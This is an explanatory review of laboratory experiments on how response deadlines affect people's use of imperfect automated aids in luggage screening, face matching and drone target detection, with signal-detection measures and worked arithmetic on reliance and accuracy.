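# Response deadlines and the use of imperfect automated aids: the laboratory experiments

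## How do these experiments impose a deadline, and what do they measure?

An automated aid recommends an answer, and a person makes the final decision. Airport screeners use software that flags suspicious bags, and passport officers use systems that compare a traveller's face with their passport photograph. The aids are sometimes wrong, and their users often have little time. Since about 2008, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have recreated this situation in the laboratory. Volunteers detect or classify something using an imperfect aid, and the experimenters vary how much time the volunteers have.

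In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task. Hurried participants depended more on the aid, and did better as a result when it was highly reliable. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found that hurried participants did worse than unhurried ones and depended on the aid no more. These findings conflict, perhaps partly because laboratories define "hurried" and "followed the aid" differently.

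### A trial from start to finish

Rieger and colleagues ran a fairly typical trial. The participant, a novice seated at a computer, sees a green or red circle for half a second. Green means the aid has found no threat in the next bag, and red means it has found one. A fixation cross (a mark that keeps the eyes centred) follows for a second and a half. Then the X-ray image of the bag appears inside a frame of the same colour, and a countdown starts from five or ten seconds. The participant presses one key for "target" or another for "no target", and the next trial begins. Unusually, participants had to uncover the image piece by piece with the mouse.

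Other experiments show the advice after participants have answered unaided. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), participants saw two photographs and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw a face-recognition system's verdict and gave a final answer. Each trial therefore gave two answers, which affects what the experiment can measure.

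Experimenters usually simulate the aid, using trials whose right answers they know and deciding beforehand where it will err. Rieger and colleagues planned eight false alarms and one miss for every block of 60 bags, which makes the aid's reliability, the share of trials on which its recommendation is correct, 85 per cent. They kept errors out of the first ten trials so that participants could build some trust, and they placed the miss near the end. Hua and colleagues had a real face-recognition network, but it got all 78 of their face pairs right, so they made the simulated aid fail on six pairs that the network had nearly got wrong, for a reliability of 92.3 per cent. They told participants that figure, whereas Rieger and colleagues told theirs only that the aid might miss a threat or signal one that was not there.

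A planned error rate lets the experimenter change one property of the aid while keeping the others constant. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared a perfect aid with one that was right 60 per cent of the time and whose errors tended to be false alerts. But a reliable aid rarely errs, so each participant sees few errors. In the study by Hua and colleagues, each participant received two wrong recommendations at each time limit. In the study by Rieger and colleagues, the aid missed only two targets per participant in total. So few errors make it hard to estimate one person's tendency to accept a bad recommendation.

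### Four ways to run out of time

Time pressure means any limit short enough to constrain the person, and a stated limit may be too long to do that. Hua and colleagues note that people with no limit take five or six seconds on average to decide whether two faces match, so a ten-second limit leaves most of them unhurried. That is presumably why it serves as the low-pressure condition.

A **response deadline** limits the time in which the person must answer. Rieger and colleagues used a countdown. The advice came two seconds before the bag, so reading it used up none of the countdown. The experimenters told participants that a late answer would count as "no target", so a late answer is a miss if the bag contains a knife and a correct response if the bag is empty. The deadline therefore pushes the recorded answers towards "no target", whatever the person thinks. One participant in the five-second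 group never pressed a key on an empty bag and instead waited for the countdown to run out.

An **exposure limit** restricts how long the material stays visible but not how long participants have to answer. Hua and colleagues removed the faces after two, five or ten seconds, and participants gave both their first and final answers while looking at a blank space. They could consider the aid's verdict for as long as they liked, but they could not look at the faces again to check it. Under a response deadline, by contrast, the image stays visible but the time to check it is limited.

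With a **time limit for a whole block**, participants decide how to divide the time among its trials. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by solving logic puzzles, and to treat as many as possible in five-minute "shifts". Time saved on one alien could be used for the next, so accepting a recommendation unchecked could be sensible even if it did not improve accuracy on that puzzle. A second timer also pressed participants to finish each puzzle, so the design combined block-level and puzzle-level time pressure. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, an experiment without any aid, gave participants an average time per face pair to keep to, and displayed their running average and the number of trials remaining.

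A limit on the total time for a set of cases is probably closer to working life than a countdown on each case. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave pathology staff ten seconds per tissue image, but acknowledged that real pathologists have a volume of specimens to get through. They wrote that participants' reactions to a countdown may not fully match their behaviour in the clinic.

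The remaining option is a **limit set from each person's own untimed speed**. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2026) reviews visual search experiments and separates studies that impose one fixed limit on everybody from studies that first measure how fast each participant works without a clock. Some researchers set no limit and only ask for speed. A three-second limit for everybody may be far too short for a slow searcher and comfortable for a quick one, in which case the group average mixes people under pressure with people who are not. A personal limit evens out the pressure, but participants no longer see the images for equal times.

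Experiments also differ in whether the same people work both with and without the limit. In their first experiment, with 159 participants, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off between shifts. Participants who had already worked under the timer behaved much as before once it was gone. This design can understate the effect of time pressure, because the trials without a timer come partly from people who have already adjusted to working with one. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, they assigned each person to one condition throughout.

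All these limits create a speed–accuracy trade-off, because people who answer sooner have gathered less evidence and make more mistakes. The experiments differ in how they count those mistakes.

### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

The share of correct answers is the simplest measure, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Reporting a target that is present is a **hit**, and failing to report it is a **miss**. Reporting a target when there is none is a **false alarm**. Someone who calls every bag dangerous never misses a target, so a high hit rate alone shows little about how well they can tell dangerous bags from safe ones.

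Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from the response criterion, both of which affect the raw rates of hits and false alarms. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain that each image produces some amount of evidence for a target in the observer's mind. Images of bags with targets produce more evidence on average, but the distributions for bags with and without targets overlap. **Sensitivity** is how well the observer (or the aid) tells targets from non-targets. In the simplest version of the theory, it is the distance between the averages of the two distributions. The **response criterion** is the amount of evidence the observer requires before answering "target". A liberal criterion requires little evidence, so it produces more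 hits and more false alarms than a conservative one, which requires much.

The usual formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations (z of .50 is 0, and z of .84 is about 1). A C of zero is neutral. Negative values are liberal, positive ones conservative.

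For example, over the 120 bags that each participant screened with the aid in Rieger and colleagues' experiment, the aid flagged 58 of 60 targets and raised 16 false alarms on 60 empty bags. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite z values, and some participants did catch every target, so Rieger and colleagues applied a log-linear correction to all rates, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. The aid's hit rate becomes 58.5/61, or .96, and its false alarm rate 16.5/61, or .27. The z values are 1.74 and −0.61, so C is −½ × (1.74 − 0.61), about −0.56, as Rieger and colleagues report. They designed the aid to be liberal because engineers of safety equipment generally accept extra false alarms to avoid misses.

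Accuracy alone would not have shown this. An aid with nine misses and nine false alarms would also be right on 102 of 120 bags, but its C would be zero and its d′ about 2.0.

The d′ of the actual aid is 1.74 + 0.61, or 2.35, whereas Rieger and colleagues give its sensitivity as 2.59. They used a different measure, d_a, which Sterchi and colleagues recommend for X-ray images:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s · z(F)]

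The simple d′ assumes that the evidence from empty bags and from target bags is equally spread out. This is probably not true of X-ray images, because a gun seen side-on is much easier to spot than a knife seen end-on, and this variety widens the target distribution. The number s is the spread for empty bags divided by the spread for target bags. With s = 1 the formula reduces to d′. The aid's rates give 2.59 with s = 0.5 and 2.55 with s = 0.6.

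Sterchi and colleagues had good reason to depart from d′. They asked professional screeners to be stricter about which bags they let through, which should change the criterion but not sensitivity. Yet for weapons and other items that the screeners knew from training, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, while d_a, with s set to 0.6, barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). In a second experiment, they estimated s from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners, and the median was 0.50.

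A deadline can also shift the criterion. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, participants who had to average four seconds or less per pair leaned towards answering "same person", even without an aid. If a deadline makes luggage screeners more conservative, d′ will overstate their sensitivity and hide part of any real loss. The correction may be less suitable for the novices Rieger and colleagues tested, because Sterchi and colleagues warn that s may be closer to 1 when sensitivity is low, as with inexperienced screeners.

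### Compliance and reliance

An aid can miss a target or signal one that isn't there, and people can follow it in two ways. **Compliance** is acting when the aid signals a target, and **reliance**, in the narrow sense, is not acting when it signals none. Many authors, including Hua and colleagues, use "reliance" for any kind of following, so its meaning varies between papers.

*Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021) links compliance to the aid's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. For the luggage aid described above, 58 of 74 alarms were right (78 per cent), as were 44 of 46 all-clears (96 per cent). A sensible participant would therefore trust its green circles, which signal an all-clear, more than its red ones.

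These shares also depend on how common targets are. In the experiment, half the bags contained a target. If only one bag in a hundred did, fewer than four of every hundred alarms would be correct for an aid with the same hit and false alarm rates. Operators who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Agreement and switching

Following the aid means giving its answer because the aid gave it. Experimenters can't observe a person's reason for an answer, so they measure behavior instead. **Agreement** is the share of trials on which the person's final answer matches the aid's, for whatever reason. **Switching** is changing one's first answer after seeing the aid's, which experimenters can measure only if they collect a first answer.

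Both measures move with time pressure even when people's readiness to follow stays the same. Suppose that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, that a person alone is right 85 per cent of the time with ample time and 70 per cent in a hurry, and that the two make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with ample time they agree on .85 × .95 + .15 × .05, or 81.5 per cent of trials, before the person has followed the aid at all. In a hurry the figure is 68 per cent. If the person then gives way on 40 per cent of disagreements in both conditions, final agreement is 88.9 per cent with ample time and 80.8 per cent in a hurry.

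| | Ample time | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 85% | 70% |
| Agreement without any following | 81.5% | 68% |
| Disagreements | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switches (40% of disagreements) | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| Final agreement | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Final accuracy | 89% | 80% |

This person's willingness to give way to the aid never changed, but agreement alone would suggest that hurried people follow the aid less, and switching alone would suggest that they follow it more. The aid's benefit also grows under time pressure, from 4 points of accuracy to 10, so a larger gain does not prove that people follow the aid more either.

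Hua and colleagues' participants switched on 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues point out that worse first answers create more occasions to switch. Their averages imply that first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time at two seconds and 68 per cent at ten. If the aid's errors were independent of the participants', the two disagreed on roughly 39 and 35 per cent of trials, and participants switched on about 45 and 42 per cent of those disagreements. On that assumption, the difference in how often they disagreed accounts for more than half of the proportional increase in switching.

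A better measure of reliance counts only the trials in which people's first answer differed from the advice, because only then could they switch to it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, uses two such measures. The first is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the advice was right, and the second is the share of right first answers that they kept when the advice was wrong. Separating the two matters because switching to the advice helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

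If participants see the advice before they answer, they give no unaided answer to compare with their final one. The experimenter can still compare their accuracy on trials where the aid was right with their accuracy on trials where it was wrong. A person who ignores the aid should do equally well on both, as long as the images the aid gets wrong are about as difficult as the rest. A person who is right on 88 per cent of trials when the aid is right and 58 per cent when it is wrong behaves as if they blindly accepted its recommendation on 30 per cent of trials.

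Numerical estimates need a different measure. Rosbach and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first without the AI and two weeks later with it. They divided the distance between a person's two estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the second estimate to the AI's figure. A person who estimated 20 per cent alone and 30 per cent with the AI, when the AI's figure was 40, would score 0.5. But people's estimates drift over two weeks even without advice, so the score can reflect changes the AI didn't cause. Someone who ignored an AI figure of 50 could still move from 30 to 35 and score 0.25.

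### The aid-alone benchmark

Most experimenters ask whether people do better with the aid than without it. A stricter test compares them with the **aid-alone benchmark**, the accuracy they would reach by always accepting the aid's answer. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the aid raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but always accepting its answer would have given 92.3 per cent.

A simulated aid's errors are fixed in advance, so the benchmark stays the same when a shorter deadline lowers the person's own accuracy. In the worked example, the unaided person trails the aid by 10 points with ample time and by 25 in a hurry. A deadline might therefore help if it got people to stop overruling a good aid. But relying more on the aid could lower accuracy when people do better alone, as participants in the 2021 luggage experiment did by a small margin.

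A person could beat the benchmark of always accepting the aid by overruling it only when it was wrong. Hua and colleagues cite work in which statistically combining independent human and machine judgements of faces did better than either alone. The benchmark also gives missed targets and false alarms the same weight. Always accepting the luggage aid gives 85 per cent accuracy and misses 2 of 60 targets. A screener with 88 per cent accuracy, whose errors are spread evenly over bags with and without targets, beats the benchmark but misses about 7 targets.

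## Do people follow a reliable aid more when they are hurried, and do they gain by it?

Stephen Rice, then at New Mexico State University, and several co-authors answered yes to both questions in a series of target-detection experiments published between 2008 and 2013. Given ample time, volunteers tended to overrule a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Given little time, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

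In these experiments, people's final answers were more accurate under a deadline, which is surprising because hurrying normally reduces accuracy. The deadline presumably did make people worse at searching, but their final answers improved because they relied less on their own searching.

### The first studies

The series began with a four-page conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice, Hughes and colleagues, 2008). Rice and Keller followed it in 2009 with an article in the journal *Cognitive Technology*, and the later papers build on that article. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the article's result as the pattern described above.

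The abstracts of the 2010 and 2013 papers give no time limits, accuracy scores or agreement rates. In their luggage study, Rieger and colleagues call the time pressure in the series "extreme", so the limits were probably tighter than their own.

Even without agreement rates, the accuracy result sets a minimum for them. If an aid is right on 95 per cent of trials, and a hurried person's final answers are too, each is wrong on 5 trials in 100. With only two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 10 of those trials. They therefore agree on at least 90 per cent of trials.

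A very good searcher would also agree with the aid that often without following it. But a deadline makes people search worse, which by itself lowers agreement, as in the worked example in the previous section. If people search worse and still match a very good aid, they have most likely taken more of their answers from it.

Rice and his co-authors seem to use "comply" to mean following the aid whichever answer it recommends, which is broader than compliance in the strict sense. Rieger and colleagues interpret the series as showing that people both act on the aid's alarms more and trust its all-clears more.

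### Why ample time can hurt

In principle, extra time should never make anyone less accurate, because a person who has looked for ten seconds can still ignore what they saw and copy the aid. If they do worse than the aid, they are giving their own impression too much weight.

Suppose half the images contain a target and the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever answer it gives. The odds are then 19 to 1 that its recommendation is correct. If the person's own evidence is independent of the aid's, they should overrule it only when that evidence alone makes them more than 95 per cent sure of the opposite answer. Someone who is 80 per cent sure has odds of 4 to 1 in their favour and 19 to 1 against. Overruling the aid would then be right in only 4 such cases in 23, or 17 per cent, even if their confidence was accurate.

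A person can outperform the aid by overruling it only when nearly certain, which may be how hurried participants sometimes did so. A target in plain view takes only a moment to spot, and someone who sees one when the aid has signalled none can safely overrule it. Failing to find a target rarely gives the same certainty, especially after a short look.

*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023), which cites Rice and Keller's experiment, offers a possible explanation for why a deadline should change how people weigh the two sources. Deciding whether to rely on an aid takes mental effort, and a demanding situation leaves less capacity for it, so people decide more by intuition than by deliberation. The paper treats this shift as a danger because it can lead to poor decisions about when to rely on the aid. In the abstract of their 2009 drone experiment, Rice and colleagues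 treat it as a possible remedy for people's tendency to depend too little on highly reliable systems.

Both views can be right, because accepting advice without much thought is a good policy only when the advice is nearly always correct. In the drone experiment, time pressure lowered performance when the aid's reliability was low.

### Does the effect outlast the deadline?

Rice and his co-authors used the term **time pressure heuristic** for the habit of accepting the aid's answer when time is short. A heuristic is a simple rule that saves effort. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) asked whether people keep following this rule once they have enough time to do without it.

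Seventy-two students at New Mexico State University performed a simulated target-detection task with a 95 per cent reliable aid. Each student completed two sessions, each either with time pressure ("speeded") or without it ("unspeeded"), in one of four orders. If the groups were equal, each had 18 students.

| Session 1 | Session 2 | What the group helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Speeded | Speeded | How well people do if the pressure continues |
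| Speeded | Unspeeded | Whether people go on following the aid once the pressure is off |
| Unspeeded | Speeded | Whether a deadline changes people who are used to having time |
| Unspeeded | Unspeeded | How much people improve through practice alone |

Students who had been hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were still hurried. They kept complying with the aid even when they had more time to overrule it.

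This matters because a deadline could produce the original effect in at least two ways. It may leave people too little time to form their own opinion, so they take the aid's answer. If so, they should go back to overruling the aid once the deadline is removed. Alternatively, the deadline may push people into a way of working that they would not otherwise have tried, and they may continue because they find that it works. The result favours the second explanation, and Rice and colleagues conclude that the students kept complying because they found that it helped them.

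If they are right, a short period of hurried practice might teach people to trust a good aid without anyone having to hurry them at work.

The students may instead have got used to answering quickly and kept doing so, which would have left them little time to overrule the aid. Swaroop and colleagues' participants also kept to their timed way of working after the timer was gone. Whether the students could have learned that complying helped them depends on feedback, since people who don't know their scores have little way of telling that following the aid has raised them.

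The finding that the two groups did equally well also comes from a small sample, with 18 people in each group. An experiment of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. It could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy after the deadline was lifted. The evidence that students went on complying is more informative here than the lack of a difference in performance.

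The aid was also equally reliable throughout, so the students never had to discover that a rule they had learned with a good aid no longer worked well, as a screener who moves to a different machine might.

Carry-over may also hide the effect in experiments where the same people work both with and without a deadline. But it cannot explain why Rieger and colleagues found no gain, because each of their participants worked under only one time limit.

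### How a simple rule can make answers more consistent

Rice and Trafimow (2012), in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency*, suggested a reason the rule might help. They drew on their own Potential Performance Theory, according to which people perform badly either because they have a poor strategy or because they apply a reasonable strategy erratically. An erratic searcher who sees the same image twice may answer "target" once and "no target" the next time.

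To separate the two, researchers have people judge the same set of trials twice. They then estimate how well each person would do if they were perfectly consistent, using a standard correction for unreliable measurement:

potential performance = r / √c

where r is the correlation between the person's answers and the correct ones, and c is the correlation between the person's answers on the two occasions. If half the trials contain a target and errors fall evenly on both kinds of trial, r is simply twice the accuracy minus 1.

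Suppose that a person follows a 95 per cent reliable aid on nine trials in ten and arbitrarily overrules it on the tenth. Their accuracy is .9 × .95 + .1 × .05, or 86 per cent, so r is .72. If they repeat the same trials with the same advice but a new arbitrary set of overrulings, they give the same answer on .9 × .9 + .1 × .1, or 82 per cent of trials, so c is .64. Dividing .72 by the square root of .64, which is .8, gives .90. That corresponds to an accuracy of 95 per cent, the same as the aid's.

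So this person's strategy is as good as the aid, and they lose nine points only because they apply it inconsistently. A deadline that stopped them from arbitrarily overruling the aid would recover those points without making them any better at finding targets.

Real people presumably overrule an aid because of something they saw or failed to see, so the example is an extreme case. Hurrying also makes people less consistent, because a short look at a difficult image gives a more erratic impression than a long one. The rule helps only if people use it instead of their own hurried search. Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2010), in *Using PPT to correct for inconsistency in a speeded task*, had already applied the theory to people working at speed.

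A person can also be consistent without being accurate. Someone who always follows an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly consistent but wrong on 40 per cent of trials.

An older experiment without an aid suggests that the principle is more general. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), participants learned from experience how often each outcome followed a cue, then predicted the outcome. In one comparison, time pressure led them to predict the likelier outcome more often, which improved their performance. If one of two outcomes follows a cue 80 per cent of the time, always predicting it gives 80 per cent accuracy, while predicting it on a random 80 per cent of trials gives only 68 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to following an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time.

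### Easy and difficult targets

Tunstall and Rice varied both the time pressure and the difficulty of the search. They found that the time pressure heuristic was less beneficial for targets that were easy to find than for difficult ones. In their abstract they also make a stronger suggestion, that the heuristic is beneficial only when the target is difficult to find. They give the weaker statement as their result, and it leaves open whether hurried people gained a little or nothing on easy targets. Tunstall, Rice and colleagues returned to the subject in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance* (2014).

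We would expect a limit of this kind from the odds. Suppose that a person working alone is right on 70 per cent of difficult images, that the aid is right on 95 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the person is right only 11 per cent of the time, so they should nearly always follow the aid. If the targets are easy enough for the person to be right on 98 per cent of images alone, they are right in 72 per cent of disagreements. A deadline that made this person follow the aid when they disagreed would lower their accuracy.

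The consistency account leads to the same expectation. *The harder the task, the more inconsistent the performance* reports three visual search experiments analyzed with Potential Performance Theory. The search was made harder by adding items to the display in the first experiment, lowering the contrast in the second, and adding distracting background material in the third. Performance fell as the search got harder, mainly because people became less consistent, with changes in their strategy playing a smaller part. A simple rule can therefore remove more inconsistency on difficult images than on easy ones, where there is little to improve.

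These experiments support the link between difficulty and consistency, but they did not vary the time allowed, so they do not show that a deadline works through that link.

Hurrying people could therefore help only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, where the aid is much better than the person and the person is inclined to overrule it when they have time. Rieger and colleagues likewise expected a gain only if the aid alone was more accurate than the human. In their experiment it was not, which may be partly because of the X-ray images they chose. The bags were cluttered, but other objects barely overlapped the gun or knife and the viewpoint was easy.

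Rice was an author of every experiment in the series on aids, and the only sample the abstracts describe was made up of students at his university. Other laboratories needed to test the effect with other tasks before anyone could treat a deadline as a way to improve the use of automation.

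## How does the aid's reliability decide whether following it helps?

The students who kept following the aid after their deadline was gone had a very reliable one. In the 2009 drone experiment, Rice and colleagues also tested an aid with low reliability. Compared with no time pressure, hurrying helped people using the reliable aid and hurt those using the unreliable one.

Earlier research had linked dependence on an aid to its reliability, the kinds of error it makes and the user's training. Rice and colleagues presented time pressure as a new factor. Their result suggests that we can't tell whether time pressure helps or hurts without knowing the aid's reliability, because the same readiness to follow the aid can do either. Simple arithmetic explains this reversal and gives the minimum reliability an aid needs before a deadline could help.

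### Following as a weighted average

Let h be the person's own accuracy, r the aid's, and q the chance that the person adopts the aid's answer when the two disagree. (They may disagree only in the person's head, if the advice arrives before any answer.) Let a be the share of trials on which both are right. The final answer can then be right in three ways:

- both are right, which happens on a share a of trials;
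- the person is right, the aid is wrong, and the person holds firm: (1 − q)(h − a);
- the aid is right, the person is wrong, and the person gives way: q(r − a).

Adding these up, a cancels out:

joint accuracy = (1 − q)h + qr

The result is an average of the two accuracies, weighted by how often the person gives way to the aid. It can also be written h + q(r − h), so following the aid more often helps if r is greater than h and hurts if r is smaller. The pair can never be more accurate than its more accurate member. The usual derivation assumes that the person and the aid make their errors independently, so that a = h × r. But because a cancels, the average holds however the errors are related, as long as q is the same on every disagreement.

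In an air traffic control task, Loft (2023, *Automated decision aids*) found that people with an aid were more accurate than people working manually when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The aid's reliability determines how often each happens.

In five experiments on face matching, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people the decisions of simulated face-recognition systems that were more than 90 per cent accurate. People did considerably better than they had alone, but consistently worse than the system. The formula also fits this common and disappointing result, because an average of the person's accuracy and the system's would fall between the two.

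Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants to judge whether a pattern of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from a 93 per cent reliable aid. They compared participants' performance with seven models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements. Two of the models are versions of this average. In the "coin flip" model, the person settles every disagreement at random, so q is .5. In the "probability matching" model, q equals the aid's reliability, so the person gives way on 93 per cent of disagreements. Participants' sensitivity was well short of what an ideal combination would have achieved, and came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models, which were probably these two.

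### How good the aid must be before a deadline helps

A deadline lowers h, the person's accuracy without the aid, because people see less, and it may raise q, the share of disagreements in which the person gives way to the aid. In an invented example, a person with ample time is right on 85 per cent of trials alone and gives way on 30 per cent of disagreements. In a hurry, the same person is right on 70 per cent and gives way on 80 per cent.

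| Aid's reliability | Ample time (h = .85, q = .3) | Hurried (h = .70, q = .8) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 90% |
| 65% | 79% | 66% |

The deadline adds 2 points with the good aid and subtracts 13 with the poor one. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern. The deadline makes no difference when the aid is right 91 per cent of the time.

That figure is higher than the person's accuracy with ample time, not merely higher than their hurried accuracy. This is true in general. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for ample time and hurry, the break-even reliability is

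r* = h₁ + (1 − q₂)(h₁ − h₂) / (q₂ − q₁)

The second term is positive whenever the deadline makes people less accurate on their own and they still sometimes overrule the aid. It makes up for the lower accuracy of the answers that hurried people still give by themselves. An aid that is only as accurate as an unhurried person therefore can't make a deadline worthwhile. This applied to the 85 per cent luggage aid, which was no more accurate than unaided people.

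The two-point gain also depends on how often the unhurried person gives way to the aid. If they settled disagreements by coin flip, giving way on 50 per cent of them, they would reach 90 per cent with the good aid, the same as in a hurry, and the break-even reliability would be 95 per cent.

The increase in following also has to be large. With the 95 per cent aid, the hurried person in the example must give way on at least 72 per cent of disagreements to match the 88 per cent they reached with ample time. Measured increases are much smaller. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, the rough estimates were 42 per cent with a long look and 45 per cent with a short one. In a pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. That score describes numerical estimates, so it isn't the same as q, but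 if q rose only from .48 to .54 in the example, accuracy with the 95 per cent aid would fall from about 90 per cent to 83.5. For the deadline to help them, Rice's participants must have changed their behaviour far more than this, or lost less accuracy of their own.

### A second drone experiment

Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, crossed the same two factors and reported the accuracy for each combination. Twenty-four students supervised a simulated drone. At each of ten points on its route, the software put red boxes around what it identified as targets, and the student accepted, corrected or rejected the selection. The software was right either 80 or 40 per cent of the time, and the students had either five or ten seconds to respond. Every student worked in all four conditions, for about seven minutes each, and also had other tasks to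 do.

| Aid's reliability | Ten seconds | Five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 86.0% | 84.9% |

The pattern resembles the one in the 2009 experiment. The shorter limit was accompanied by a gain of nearly 8 points with the better aid and a loss of 1 point with the worse one, but the evidence that the effect of the time limit depended on reliability is weak (p = .07).

The formula also probably doesn't explain the gain. With the 40 per cent aid and ten seconds, students were right 86 per cent of the time. A weighted average of h and .40 can be that high only if h is at least .86, so the students were apparently more accurate without an aid than either aid was. If so, following the 80 per cent aid more should have hurt them. With that aid and ten seconds, they were right 77.8 per cent of the time, but a weighted average can't be lower than both the aid's accuracy and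 the students' own. Chance may account for some of this, since the standard error of the 77.8 per cent figure is about 4 points and each student saw only ten sets of images per condition.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ten seconds was so long that students lost interest. If a student did nothing before time ran out, the software accepted its own selection, so missed deadlines counted as following the aid, whatever the student thought. Those responses would tend to be right with the better aid and wrong with the worse one. Students took between 2.4 and 2.8 seconds per image on average, so the five-second limit probably constrained them only occasionally.

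### When people choose which advice to follow

The weighted average assumes that people give way equally often whether the aid is right or wrong. They probably don't, because someone who is right has usually seen better evidence than someone who is wrong. Let q_R be the chance of giving way when the aid is right and the person wrong, and q_W the chance when it is the other way round. With independent errors,

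joint accuracy = h + q_R · r(1 − h) − q_W · h(1 − r)

Following the aid now helps if q_R / q_W is greater than h(1 − r) / [r(1 − h)]. For the hurried person with the 65 per cent aid, that threshold is about 1.26, so they gain if they are more than about 1.26 times as likely to accept its good advice as its bad advice. If they accept 90 per cent of the good advice and 40 per cent of the bad, they are right 78 per cent of the time, more often than either the person or the aid alone. With ample time, the threshold for the same aid rises to about 3, because a person who is right more often has more correct answers to lose. For a hurried person with the 95 per cent aid, it is only 0.12, so following helps even someone who cannot tell good advice from bad.

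Researchers often test for selectivity by comparing how much people rely on the aid when it is right and when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), in an experiment without a deadline, found more reliance on correct AI predictions than on incorrect ones, and took this as a sign of discernment. This inference is unsafe when researchers measure reliance by agreement. The unhurried person in the example gives way on 30 per cent of disagreements whether the aid is right or wrong, but still agrees with it on 89.5 per cent of the trials where it is right and 40.5 per cent of those where it is wrong. The difference arises only because the person is often right without the aid.

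An ideal user would follow the aid as selectively as their own evidence allows. In the contingent criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley call the standard account of how people use yes-or-no advice, the user needs less evidence to say "target" when the aid signals one and more when it doesn't. The more reliable the aid, the further this response criterion should move. People move it in the right direction, but by too little. If the person in the example moved it by the right amount, and the simplest version of signal detection theory held, they would reach 96 per cent accuracy with the good aid and ample time, and 95 per cent in a hurry. With the poor aid, they would reach 86 per cent with ample time and 73 per cent in a hurry.

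So for an ideal user the deadline never helps, and with the poor aid it costs 13 points.

The other assumption to relax is that the person and the aid find different items hard. Both may miss a knife seen end-on, for example. This makes no difference to joint accuracy as long as q is constant, but it limits how much a person can gain by choosing when to follow the aid. If a 70 per cent accurate person and a 95 per cent accurate aid err independently, at least one of them is right on 98.5 per cent of trials. If the aid errs only where the person does too, that figure is 95 per cent, and even perfect selection is no more accurate than always accepting the aid's answer.

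### Advice of two qualities from two sources

*Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Van Rossum, 2025), tested how willingly people follow better and worse advice when hurried. Its 74 participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Each participant received advice at both levels of accuracy, with and without time pressure. Some received it from an AI system and others from a human expert.

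Van Rossum analysed the answers and response times with a **drift diffusion model**, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Advice could move the starting point, so that the person leans towards one answer before looking, or it could change the rate at which the evidence pushes the total towards one answer. Van Rossum found that advice acted mainly through the starting point, and that the lean towards the advice was stronger when the advice was better and when time was short.

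A person who starts out leaning toward the advice will still reject it if they have plenty of time and see clear evidence against it. When a deadline forces them to answer after gathering little evidence, that initial lean decides more of their answers, including ones where the advice is wrong. On this reading, time pressure raises q partly by making people less selective, although the thesis did not test that directly.

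The effect of time pressure depended on whether the advice came from a human or an AI. With human advice, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate, the pattern that would help people most. With AI advice, time pressure did not increase reliance on the more accurate advice. Participants with enough time tended not to follow AI advice that was 60 per cent accurate, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and time pressure reduced this tendency.

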